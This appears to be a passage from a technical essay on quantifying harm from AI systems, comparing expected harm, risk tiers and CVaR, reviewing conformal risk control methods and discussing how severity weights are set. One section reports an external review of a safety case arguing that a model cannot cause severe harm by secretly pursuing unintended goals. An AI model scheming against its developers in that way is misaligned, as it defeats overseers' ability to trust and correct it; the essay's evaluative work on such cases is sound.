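Expected harm doesn't have this problem. The expected harm of a mixture is the average of the expected harms of its parts, so two systems above the limit can't produce a mixture below it. Evans and Verlander therefore recommended minimising the average harm from accidents. In its later guidance for chemical sites, HSE also came to prefer the expected number of deaths as a measure of risk to the public, after research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight.

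### Harms with no common unit

The main argument for tiers is that they don't require an exchange rate between kinds of harm. HSE pointed out that adding up risks may call for weights that people disagree on, such as how to compare a child's death with an elderly person's, or a death from cancer with other deaths. AI systems can cause an even wider range of harms, including insults, leaked medical records and deleted work. People can agree that a death belongs in a higher tier than deleted files without agreeing on how many deleted files are as bad as a death.

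Tiers don't avoid the comparison entirely, though. In the example with three limits, the regulator allows 0.02 units of harm per request from everyday failures, 0.02 from sensitive ones and 0.1 from critical ones. A model with 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ critical failures per request and no others would cause 0.11 units of harm per request and be rejected, while a model at all three limits would cause 0.14 and pass. If the weights are right, the regulator would be rejecting the less harmful model. Koessler and colleagues make a related argument for measuring different risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Without a common unit, a company may unintentionally hold cyberattacks to a much stricter standard than biological weapons, for example.

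Another problem is that the limit changes abruptly at the boundaries between tiers. Under the FAA's definitions, a failure condition that kills one passenger is hazardous and one that kills two is catastrophic, so the second death makes the limit a hundred times stricter. The limit is then the same for two deaths as for three hundred. Tiers also give no way to choose between two models that both pass, or that fail in different tiers.

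These problems are less serious than having no limit on catastrophes, and a regulator can use tiers alongside expected harm, as Abbas and colleagues do.

### The average over the worst cases

CVaR, which *SHARP* reported for the worst 5 percent of prompts, combines features of both approaches. Like expected harm, it is an average, but it covers only the worst fraction 1 − β of cases, for a chosen level β.

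For the worst one in 100,000 requests, β is 0.99999. Model 1 has a sensitive failure about once in 100,000 requests and a critical failure once in ten billion, so practically all of its worst cases are sensitive failures, each doing 1,000 units of harm. One in 100,000 of these cases is a critical failure, which does 100 million units of harm and so adds 1,000 to the average. Model 1's CVaR is therefore about 2,000. For Model 2, one in 1,000 of the worst cases is a critical failure, which brings its CVaR to about 100,000.

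| Share of requests in the average | Model 1 | Model 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (expected harm) | 0.03 | 1.0 | 33 |
| Worst 1 in 20 | 0.6 | 20 | 33 |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 50 |
| Worst 1 in a billion | 10 million | 100 million | 10 |
| Worst 1 in ten billion | 100 million | 100 million | 1 |

The comparison depends heavily on the share of requests CVaR covers. Both models fail on no more than about 1 percent of requests, so the worst 5 percent contains all of their harm, and the comparison is the same as for expected harm. If the share is too small, CVaR is the harm of the worst failure and does not reflect how often it happens. At a share of one in ten billion, the two models look equally dangerous, although Model 2 has a hundred times as many critical failures.

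Value at risk, a simpler statistic, gives only the loss at which the worst cases begin. For the worst one in 100,000, it is 1,000 units for Model 1 and 1 unit for Model 2, which wrongly makes Model 2 look safer. Value at risk doesn't count losses beyond that threshold, so it misses Model 2's critical failures. Chen and colleagues prefer CVaR for this reason.

### CVaR as a capped reweighting

CVaR can also be written as a minimum. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, give the standard formula:

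**CVaR = the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of t + (average of the loss in excess of t) / (1 − β)**

A loss below t counts as an excess of zero. For Model 1, the best threshold t is 1,000. Only critical failures exceed it. They occur once in ten billion requests and exceed it by almost 100 million units, so the average excess is about 0.01. Dividing this by 1 − β (0.00001) gives 1,000, and adding the threshold gives 2,000 again.

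The formula leads to a second description of CVaR, called its dual form. Suppose an adversary can change the probability of each case (a request together with the system's answer) to make the average loss as high as possible, but can't multiply any case's probability by more than 1 / (1 − β). Three steps show that the average loss can't exceed CVaR.

1. For any threshold t, the adversary's average loss is at most t plus the adversary's average excess over t.
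2. No case has become more than 1 / (1 − β) times as likely, so the adversary's average excess is at most the ordinary average excess divided by 1 − β.
3. The adversary's average loss is therefore at most t + (average excess) / (1 − β) for every t, including the t that makes this smallest. That smallest value is CVaR.

The adversary can reach this bound by making the worst 1 − β of cases as likely as the cap allows and giving everything else a probability of zero. The result is the average over the worst cases, so:

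**CVaR = the highest expected loss under any measure that makes no event more than 1 / (1 − β) times as likely as it is under P**

CVaR therefore reweights ordinary use, as Q does, but it caps how much more likely anything can become. In the running example, Q makes critical requests 8.3 million times as likely as they are under P, whereas the CVaR for the worst one in 100,000 can make nothing more than 100,000 times as likely. Q is also the same for every model, while CVaR's reweighting concentrates on each model's own worst failures. CVaR still needs severity weights because it averages losses.

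The dual form also shows that CVaR limits expected harm under some changes in traffic. If no kind of request becomes more than 100,000 times as common, and Model 1's failure rate on each kind stays the same, its expected harm can't rise above 2,000 units per request. For example, if attackers made critical requests 100,000 times as common, those requests would make up 1 percent of traffic and Model 1's expected harm would be about 1,000 units per request.

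CVaR passes half of the coin-toss test. If two systems both exceed a CVaR limit, so does any mixture of them. For each threshold t, the formula gives the mixture the average of the two systems' values, and the minimum of an average can't be lower than the average of the two minimums. But a mixture of two acceptable systems can be unacceptable. Suppose one system does 1 unit of harm on every request, and another does 2 units on a quarter of requests and none on the rest. The average harm over the worst half of requests is 1 for each system, but 1.25 for a service that chooses between them at random for each request. Expected harm passes both halves of the test.

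### Keeping the worst cases under a limit

Conformal risk control, which adjusts a system's caution until its average loss is under a limit, has versions that limit CVaR instead. Chen and colleagues developed one that works with any language model without retraining it. It requires human harm ratings for a sample of answers and an automatic scorer that can rate new ones.

1. For each of n sample prompts, the model writes a set of candidate answers. The automatic scorer and the human raters score all of them.
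2. For each possible cutoff, the method keeps only the answers that the scorer rates below it. The prompt's loss is the worst human rating among the answers that remain, or zero if none remain, because the system then refuses.
3. At each cutoff, the method estimates CVaR from the prompts with the highest losses and adds a margin for sampling error.
4. It chooses the highest cutoff at which the estimate plus margin is within the limit, provided that every lower cutoff is also within it.

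In use, the system keeps generating answers until the scorer rates one below the cutoff. The guarantee holds even if the scorer is poor, because human ratings determine the cutoff, but the system may have to generate more answers to find an acceptable one.

The main version's guarantee holds only approximately, but more closely as the sample grows. It assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, that ratings have a known maximum and that losses vary continuously. The losses in the running example take only a few values, so they don't meet the last assumption. Chen and colleagues also tried two stricter versions whose guarantees hold for any sample size.

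They tested all three on 10,000 prompts from a collection designed to elicit toxic language, with 40 answers to each from Llama 2 7B, an older open model. An existing toxicity classifier replaced the human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it served as the automatic scorer. They set the cutoff on 60 percent of the prompts and checked it on the rest, for the worst 50, 25 and 10 percent of cases. All three versions kept CVaR within the limit. The main version was the least conservative and generated the fewest extra answers. The number of extra answers fell as the scorer's ratings matched the classifier's more closely.

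The worst 10 percent of 6,000 prompts is 600 cases, which is plenty. But 6,000 prompts will usually contain no case from the worst one in 100,000. The main version's estimate of CVaR would then be the largest loss in the sample, and its formula for the margin would give zero. A sample from Model 2 would almost certainly contain a few everyday failures and nothing worse, so the main version would estimate a CVaR of 1 unit when the true figure is 100,000. By contrast, the simpler of the two stricter versions would refuse every request, because with 6,000 prompts it assumes the maximum possible loss for the worst 1.8 percent of cases.

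Yeh and colleagues use the formula with the threshold t to turn CVaR into an ordinary average. They choose t from separate data, replace each loss L with t + (excess of L over t) / (1 − β), and apply conformal risk control to the new losses. Any t gives a valid limit, because CVaR is the smallest average of the new losses over all t. A good choice of t only makes the system less cautious. The guarantee is otherwise the same kind as in conformal risk control, and losses must still have a known cap.

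The method divides the cap by 1 − β, which makes it much larger. With a cap of 1, 66 examples without any loss are enough to limit the average loss over the worst 15 percent to 0.1. In the running example, with a cap of 100 million, limiting the CVaR of the worst one in 100,000 to 2,000 units takes about five billion examples, even if none shows a loss.

The method can also handle some harmful refusals. Yeh and colleagues prove a version for CVaR in which more caution can reduce the loss on some cases and increase it on others, which the original method doesn't allow. But the largest possible loss at the most cautious setting must be within the limit. If refusing a critical request did a million units of harm, 1 percent of the worst possible, the method couldn't guarantee a limit of 2,000.

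Yeh and colleagues also built the method into training, so a model learns to perform well under the limit instead of having it imposed afterwards. This improved average performance in two applications, finding tumours in medical images and operating battery storage for profit. They didn't test it on language models.

In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that future requests resemble past ones. Their method adjusts the cutoff after every request. It computes the same transformed loss with its current threshold, then lowers the cutoff if the result is above the limit and raises it if below. It also updates the threshold as it learns how large the worst losses are. They prove that if losses have a known maximum, the average over the worst share of losses after T requests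 exceeds the limit by at most a constant divided by √T, even if an adversary chooses the requests.

They tested it on toxic answers from Llama 3.2-3B, with a limit of 0.1 on the worst 15 percent, and again used a classifier in place of human raters. CVaR stayed close to 0.1 both when the mix of answers was stable and when they made the mix more toxic over time. A fixed cutoff, set on the first 1,000 samples, kept CVaR well below the limit throughout. The experiment therefore shows that adjusting the cutoff avoids unnecessary refusals, but it doesn't show that adjusting prevents harm a fixed cutoff would allow. In a second test, the method divided money between shares and government bonds using data from 1991 to 2025. CVaR stayed near the target throughout, rising modestly during crises such as the one in 2008.

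The constant grows quickly as the share of worst cases shrinks. If losses run from 0 to 1, its main part is about 14 for the worst 15 percent, so it takes nearly 19,000 requests before the proof can keep the excess to 0.1, which is as large as the limit. For the worst one in 100,000, the constant is about 2.5 billion and the same guarantee takes about 6 × 10²⁰ requests, or some 700 million years at 2.5 billion requests a day. The method would probably do better in practice than the worst-case proof guarantees, but it can only react to losses after they have happened, which is too late if one of them is a catastrophe.

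## How can severity weights be set?

Expected harm and CVaR both need a severity weight for every failure, and tiers need a decision about which failures belong together. Most AI safety benchmarks provide neither. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79 percent) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. For the rest, the designers chose the levels themselves, had a language model assign them, or gave no reason.

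Numbered levels look like an improvement on pass or fail, but they aren't severity weights.

### Why a 1-to-5 scale doesn't supply weights

Like the severity grades described earlier, a scale from 1 to 5 only puts harms in order. Anyone who averages the ratings assumes the steps are equal, and anyone who multiplies by them assumes a 4 is twice as bad as a 2.

Road safety shows how unequal the steps between severity grades can be. Doctors grade injuries from 1 to 6, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2011) gave each grade a fraction of the value of preventing a death, so that officials could compare the benefits of safety rules with their costs. The last column below multiplies those fractions by $14.2 million, the department's current value for preventing a death.

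| Grade | Injury | Fraction of a death | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| 2 | Moderate | 0.047 | $670,000 |
| 3 | Serious | 0.105 | $1.5 million |
| 4 | Severe | 0.266 | $3.8 million |
| 5 | Critical | 0.593 | $8.4 million |
| 6 | Unsurvivable | 1 | $14.2 million |

By the department's weights, a grade 2 injury does almost 16 times as much harm as a grade 1 injury, but a grade 6 injury does less than twice as much as a grade 5 injury. One minor and one critical injury have an average grade of 3, the same as two serious injuries, but the first pair does almost three times as much harm by these weights.

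The steps between severity levels can be much larger for AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's answers and reasons. For each risk, they divided 100 points of probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. Level 3 covers financial losses from $1 million to $100 million, level 4 covers $100 million to $10 billion, and level 5 starts at $100 billion. The researchers then averaged the levels as if they were evenly spaced.

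As a result, very different risks got almost the same score. Dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to help develop weapons, scored 3.49, and false information scored 3.44. But the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 12.8 percent for false information. If every catastrophe cost $1 trillion, the expected loss from catastrophes would be $215 billion for dangerous capabilities and $128 billion for false information. The first loss is 68 percent higher than the second, but its score is only 1.5 percent higher. Saeri and colleagues publish the chance of a catastrophe next to each average score, so readers can see the difference.

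Some benchmarks build the same assumption into a formula. *SciHazard* (2026), which tests whether models help with dangerous science, scores each answer like this:

**score = hazard level of the request (1 to 5) × (how usable the answer is + how much risk it adds) / 8**

The two ratings in brackets each run from 1 to 4, and a refusal scores zero. A full answer to a request at the highest hazard level therefore counts five times as much as a full answer at the lowest. On the injury scale, the worst grade counts 333 times as much as the mildest. A model that gave six full answers at level 1 would score worse than a model that gave one at level 5, because of how the levels are numbered.

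### Putting a price on harm

Money is the most familiar common unit, and governments already use it to value preventing deaths. The figure of $14.2 million per death reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their risk by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

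*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* gives a worked example for AI, multiplying five factors to estimate how much a company would pay in a year because its chatbot reproduced copyrighted text.

| Factor | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a year | 3.65 million | 1,000 daily users making 10 requests each |
| Share that try to get past the safeguards | about 1% | 9,845 of 1,039,785 WildChat conversations |
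| Share of those that get infringing text | 0.6% | GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on a benchmark |
| Share of infringements that end in a lawsuit | 0.2% | 3,944 US lawsuits a year against about 2 million takedown notices |
| Damages per lawsuit | $31,591 | 202 US awards from 2011 to 2020 |

The service would produce about 219 infringing answers a year and face a lawsuit about once every two years, at an average cost of about $14,000 a year. The researchers rounded each factor to the nearest power or half-power of ten and got $10,000, which they offer as an illustration. They acknowledge that one factor is a stand-in. Nobody knows what share of attempts to get past the safeguards concern copyright, so they counted all of them. This biases the estimate upward, but they also left out people who simply ask for a copyrighted text, which biases it downward.

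The last factor, $31,591, has a less visible problem. It is the average of the logarithms of the awards, converted back to dollars, so it describes a typical award. Calculating expected harm requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards pull up. The researchers report that awards two standard deviations above the middle are about $2.9 million. If the awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the ordinary average is about 13 times the typical award, or $400,000, and the yearly cost is closer to $180,000 than $14,000. The mistake matters most when severity varies a lot, as it does for AI failures.

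The estimate also measures the company's loss, but a weight meant to reflect harm should measure the victim's. An author whose book a chatbot gives away may lose sales whether or not anyone sues, yet in this calculation 99.8 percent of infringements cost the company nothing. A company that used its own liability as the severity weight would give almost no weight to harms whose victims rarely sue.

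Some harms are hard to value in money, no matter who does the valuing. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that violations of fundamental rights are hard to measure, because a loss of privacy may leave no visible evidence and its size depends on whose perspective one takes. Courts do sometimes set a sum, and the paper cites a case in which an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 in damages. But a developer needs to know the number of victims as well as the sum for each, and there could be millions of victims if a widely used system is at fault.

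### Asking experts

Experts can supply weights directly, without converting harms into money. The same review of benchmarks includes a trial benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. Its severity levels, 0 to 3, come from a scale clinicians use to decide how urgently a young person needs help. The researchers asked experts to turn the levels into weights and ended up with 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

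By the experts' weights, one failure at level 3 is as bad as two and a half at level 2 or ten at level 1. The choice of weights can change which chatbot looks safer. Suppose one chatbot fails five times at level 1 and another fails once at level 3. If the weights rise in equal steps, the first chatbot's weighted harm is 1.67 and the second's is 1. With the experts' weights, the first chatbot's falls to 0.5 and the second's is still 1.

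The weights had little effect on the benchmark's most striking result, though. The researchers estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol does about 14 times as much potential harm as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in conversations about suicide attempts. Both models gave inadequate answers 12.5 percent of the time, and the gap comes mainly from the assumption that ChatGPT has 59 percent of these conversations and Claude 3 percent. The estimate measures total harm across all users, so it is of little use to a worried parent choosing between the models.

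Elicitation works best in a narrow field whose experts see the harms regularly. Clinicians, for example, have seen many teenagers at each of the four levels. Experts have no comparable experience of AI catastrophes, and those in Saeri and colleagues' study disagreed most about the probability of such events. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do.

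Another problem with a broad scale is that experts have to compare unlike harms. Saeri and colleagues used ten areas of harm, including injury, financial loss, privacy and democracy, and described each level in each area. They admit that descriptions at the same level may not be equally severe. "Authoritarian lock-in" is at level 5 alongside a million deaths, although it might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. After a trial run, they also raised the start of level 5 from a loss of $10 billion to $100 billion, because estimates of the yearly damage from some AI risks were already above $10 billion. Level 4 still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

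### Thresholds in deaths and dollars

Laws usually set a harm threshold instead of assigning weights. California's SB 53, a 2025 law for developers of the most capable models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

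A threshold like this is a severity weight that can only be 0 or 1. Ten incidents that each kill 40 people all get 0, while an incident that kills 60 people gets the same weight of 1 as one that kills six million. The threshold is useful for deciding when a company has to report a risk or take precautions, but it doesn't help decide which of two catastrophes to work harder to prevent.

Any threshold that mentions both deaths and dollars implies a dollar value for each death, even if its drafters didn't intend one. SB 53 sets its threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion, which implies $20 million a death. The draft with a threshold of 100 people implied $10 million. Both are near the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million. Level 5 on Saeri and colleagues' scale begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies only $100,000 a death. SB 53's figure is 200 times as high,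 but it is unlikely that anyone involved believes the people harmed in one case are worth 200 times as much as those in the other.

AI companies mostly set their thresholds by what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their wording for cyberattacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out when the company must add safeguards, has a "High" level for models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting important software flaws. A "Critical" model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. Neither level specifies an amount of harm. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to harm, but only as "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic dropped its cyber category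 in February 2026 without having set a threshold.

Anterola and colleagues tried to translate these levels into dollars. For each kind of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the loss per success, with and without AI, and took the difference. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in losses. Most of the inputs are their own guesses, and they left out AI's help to defenders, so the total could be well off. About 73 percent of the loss comes from phishing, commodity malware and similar crimes, none of which would come close to $1 billion in one incident. That harm would get no weight under a threshold like SB 53's, but it would be the largest part of a sum of expected harm. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their yearly total and the law's single-incident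 figure measure different things.

They counted harm from biological weapons in casualties rather than dollars, to avoid what they call a contestable conversion, and concluded that the evidence was too limited to set a numerical threshold.

### Ranking harms without numbers

If numerical severity weights are too uncertain, a developer can rank harms by severity instead. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue that numerical severity scores for AI incidents are often arbitrary, and cite a finding that curators of one incident database often rated the same incident differently. Their method needs only an order of severity. Using human-annotated incidents from a public repository of AI controversies, they calculated how concentrated each type of harm is in particular severity levels, with an index that resembles the Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality. Political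 and physical harms were the most concentrated, so they recommend dealing with those first. The ranking by concentration stayed much the same when they changed the order of severity or added noise to the annotations.

That stability is useful for setting priorities, but the concentration of harm doesn't determine its size. Vei and colleagues compare their index with an older one, the Criticality Index, which averages the severity ranks of incidents. When both use the same ordering, each is a linear function of the other. An average of ranks depends on how many incidents are at each level, not on how much worse one level is than the next. So neither index can show whether one death outweighs a thousand insults, and calculating expected harm requires that comparison.

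Order alone can settle some comparisons, however. Suppose failures have levels 1 to K, with weights w₁ to w_K that never fall as the level rises. Then:

**expected harm = the sum, over all levels k, of (w_k − w_{k−1}) × (rate of failures at level k or above)**

Here w₀ is zero. The formula works because a failure at level 3 counts in the rates for level 1 or above, level 2 or above, and level 3 or above, and the three increments add up to w₃. No increment is negative, so a model with a lower rate than another at every such threshold does no more harm under any weights that never decrease with severity.

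OpenAI's replay of coding tasks nearly passes this test. GPT-6 Astra got fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol at level 1 or above and at level 3 or above, and neither got any at level 4. If the flags are right and levels 1 and 2 count as one tier, we can conclude without weights that Astra did less harm on those tasks.

The running example doesn't pass this test, because Model 2 fails less often overall but has 100 times as many critical failures. Someone who would accept any number of critical failures to avoid one more spoiled email would choose Model 2. Ruling out that choice takes at least a rough numerical weight, not just a ranking of harms.

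### Severity includes the chance of real harm

A chatbot's answer doesn't hurt anyone until somebody acts on it, so a severity weight has to include the chance that somebody does. In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) criticise safety tests that measure only how bad a threat would be. They propose multiplying severity by the likelihood that somebody carries out the threat after getting the answer, which they estimate from the resources needed to carry it out. The result, which they call "expected harm", is a weight for one harmful answer. Multiplying it by how often the request comes in and how often the model fails on it gives the expected harm per request.

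Suppose one failure could contribute to a disaster that causes a billion units of harm, but only one in a million people who got the answer would go through with it. Another could contribute to a fraud that causes 100,000 units of harm, and one in ten people would go through with it. If the weights reflect only the worst outcome, the first failure weighs 10,000 times as much as the second. Multiplying the harm by its likelihood instead gives the first a weight of 1,000 and the second a weight of 10,000.

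The harm also depends on how much the answer helped, compared with what the person could have done without it. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a response by how much of an attack it performs, how much harm the attack would do, and how much expertise the user would have needed otherwise. The framework covers more than one attack per response, because the same response can be useful for several attacks of very different severity. It also uses how often legitimate users make such a request, rather than the user's intention, which a model can't check.

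*SciHazard* applies a similar idea through two ratings that its formula adds together, but they can change a score by at most a factor of four. The chance that an answer leads to harm can vary by factors of thousands or millions. Because of this cap, the benchmark's scores mostly measure the subject of the request.

These likelihoods are hard to measure, and a company that estimates them from its own records has an incentive to record fewer incidents. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that a provider that estimates probability from observed incidents can get zero by collecting no data. The weight would then be zero too, however bad the harm.

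### How precise do the weights have to be?

Some decisions need only rough severity weights. In the running example, Model 1 is the better choice whenever a critical failure does more than about 1.8 million units of harm. This break-even weight is the extra harm per request from Model 1's everyday and sensitive failures (0.018 units) divided by Model 2's extra rate of critical failures (about one in 100 million requests).

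A rough weight for critical failures is enough, because the choice depends only on whether one is worse than 1.8 million everyday failures, such as spoiled emails. Suppose an everyday failure wastes a dollar's worth of time, a sensitive one costs $1,000, and a critical one kills one person. The break-even value of a death is then $1.8 million. The Department of Transportation's value is nearly eight times as high, and its 2012 value of $9.1 million was five times as high, so both lead to the same choice. The $100,000 per death implied by Saeri and colleagues' scale would reverse it, but few people would defend that figure as the value of a life.

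The break-even weight depends on the other weights. If a sensitive failure does 10,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, Model 1's larger number of sensitive failures matters more, and the break-even weight rises to about 10 million, which is still a tenth of the weight in the example.

A pass mark leaves much less room for error. Suppose a regulator allows at most 0.05 units of expected harm per request. Model 1's everyday and sensitive failures account for 0.02, leaving 0.03 for critical failures.

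| Harm of one critical failure | Model 1's expected harm | Model 2's expected harm | Critical failure rate that Model 1 could have and still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.020 | 0.012 | 30% |
| 10 million | 0.021 | 0.10 | 3% |
| 100 million | 0.030 | 1.0 | 0.3% |
| 1 billion | 0.12 | 10 | 0.03% |

Model 1 is better than Model 2 in the last three rows, but its actual failure rate on critical requests is 0.1 percent, so it passes in the third row and fails in the fourth. Each tenfold increase in the weight cuts the permitted failure rate to a tenth. By the rule of three, it also means ten times as many critical requests must be tested without a failure, which raises the number from 1,000 in the third row to 10,000 in the fourth. A company that wanted to pass could avoid 9,000 tests by arguing for the lower weight.

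Anterola and colleagues' cyber estimate behaves in the same way. Their figure of $68 billion in added loss from public access assumes that cybercrime does $500 billion of damage a year, but the damage could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added loss changes in proportion, so it could be between $14 billion and $136 billion. That whole range is far above the $1 billion they use for comparison, so their conclusion about public access holds. But the uncertainty does affect how far a company would have to restrict access. To reduce the added loss to $1 billion, it would have to cut exposure to 1.5 percent of the level under public access by the central damage estimate, 7 percent by the lowest and 0.7 percent by the highest. Whether carefully vetted access is safe enough depends on which figure is right.

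A developer choosing between models should work out the break-even weight first, and may then not need to argue about the weights. A regulator who wants a pass mark has to set the weights before testing starts. Otherwise, the company being tested will have a strong reason to negotiate them afterwards.

### Who sets the weights?

Governments have set such weights in public, and their choices are sometimes disputed. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates goods such as toys and cots, decided to value preventing a child's death at twice as much as preventing an adult's. It reversed the decision in February 2026, in a Federal Register (2026) notice that quotes the economist Kip Viscusi, who had told the commission there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. The same dispute could arise over a chatbot for schools if a test counted harm to children double. The commission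 did, however, publish its proposal, receive written objections from outsiders and explain publicly why it changed its mind.

Severity weights can depend on who rates the harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* describes a study in which people from different groups rated the same chatbot responses. Men rated them as less toxic than women did, and conservative and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants did. If a benchmark designer uses the majority rating, the people most exposed to a harm may have no influence on its weight. The researchers recommend asking affected communities and, where appropriate, keeping the disagreement visible. A developer could do this by calculating expected harm separately with each group's weights. If one model has the lowest expected harm under every set of weights, the groups don't need to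 agree on the weights to choose it.

Human rights law offers a standard that many countries already accept. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose that AI systems respect rights that protect people from interference, such as the right to life and the protection of property. An adjudicating body would make the final decision on whether a behaviour violates a right, and AI systems would learn to predict its rulings. This would be a legitimate way to decide what counts as a failure. But each ruling would be yes or no, so a theft and a killing would both count as violations, and someone would still have to decide how severe each one is.

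AI companies have sometimes declined to decide for themselves which harms count as severe. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use, for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. In it, DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers hadn't intended. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, found no definition of severe harm in it. In other work, DeepMind had described severe harm as harm consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, and had written that whether a given harm is severe "is the purview of society".

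DeepMind has a point, since a company that sets its own severity threshold can choose one that it meets. But society hasn't set a threshold either, and the reviewers objected that without one nobody can check the claim. They thought DeepMind should at least have stated what scale of harm it meant. They also asked why the safety case gave no assurance about less severe harms. And they found no analysis of criticality, which engineers use to decide how much evidence a hazard requires. Carmakers, for example, consider how severe a harm would be, how exposed people are to it, and whether anyone could control it. The reviewers assessed Gemini's criticality themselves and concluded that it was probably high.

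The reviewers had to choose their own threshold for severe harm, which they set at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They then looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm without any skill at deception, and offered two. In July 2024, a faulty software update by the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a programming error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million, which is below the reviewers' threshold.

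## What if the worst harm has no known upper limit?

The severity weight of a critical failure is the average harm over all its possible outcomes. The running example sets it at 100 million units, but most critical failures might do much less harm, and a few might do far more. If nobody knows how bad the worst could be, the average is hard to estimate and may not be finite.

### Averages that never settle

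A gambling puzzle shows how an average can be infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the St Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli introduced in a letter in 1713. A player flips a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. Each prize is twice as large as the one before and half as likely, so each adds $1 to the average. The list of prizes never ends, so the average is infinite, even though half of players win only $2.

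Harm can behave in the same way. The usual model is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest harm is 1 unit, then for any larger harm h:

**chance that the harm exceeds h = 1 / hᵃ**

The tail exponent a sets how quickly large harms become rare. If a is 1, harms between 10 and 100 units are a tenth as common as harms between 1 and 10, but ten times as large. Each tenfold band therefore adds the same amount to the average, about 2.3 units, so the average is infinite. The average is also infinite if a is below 1, because each band adds more than the last. If a is above 1, each band adds less, and the average is a / (a − 1).

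If harm grows tenfold with each point on the severity scale, the slope b that Wang fitted to language models' errors in *ERRORQUAKE* is a tail exponent of this kind. The slope averaged slightly below 1, so on that assumption the average harm is finite only because the scale has a maximum.

When the exponent is between 1 and 2, the true average is finite, but most samples have an average below it. With an exponent of 1.1, the true average is 11 units. A record of 1,000 past failures has an even chance of containing none above about 744 units. If it contains none, its average will be around 5.3, because more than half of the expected harm comes from larger failures. As samples grow, the share with an average below the true one approaches 1/a, where a is the exponent. This limit is 91 percent for an exponent of 1.1 and 67 percent for 1.5. A developer who honestly based the severity weight on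 past incidents would therefore probably set it too low.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) treats death tolls from wars as very heavy-tailed, although no war can kill more people than are alive. In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) estimate the average in such cases by stretching the scale so that the upper limit moves to infinity, fitting a heavy tail to the stretched data, and then undoing the stretch. For wars above the lower size thresholds, this average was almost three times the plain average of the recorded wars. The method needs the upper limit as an input, which is easy to supply for deaths.

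### The dismal theorem

The economist Weitzman argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that ignorance alone can produce a heavy tail. He asks how much people should give up today to be sure of one more unit of consumption in about two centuries, when climate change may have done great damage. The simplest version of the argument has four steps.

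1. The logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If economists knew how wide the curve was, the answer would be finite.
2. They have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, so there is always a small chance that the true width is much larger than the data suggest.
3. Averaging over all the possible widths turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. The probability of an extreme fall now shrinks only as a power of its size.
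4. People value each remaining unit more as they get poorer, and this value grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls. Exponential growth eventually outruns any power, so the average is infinite.

More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough.

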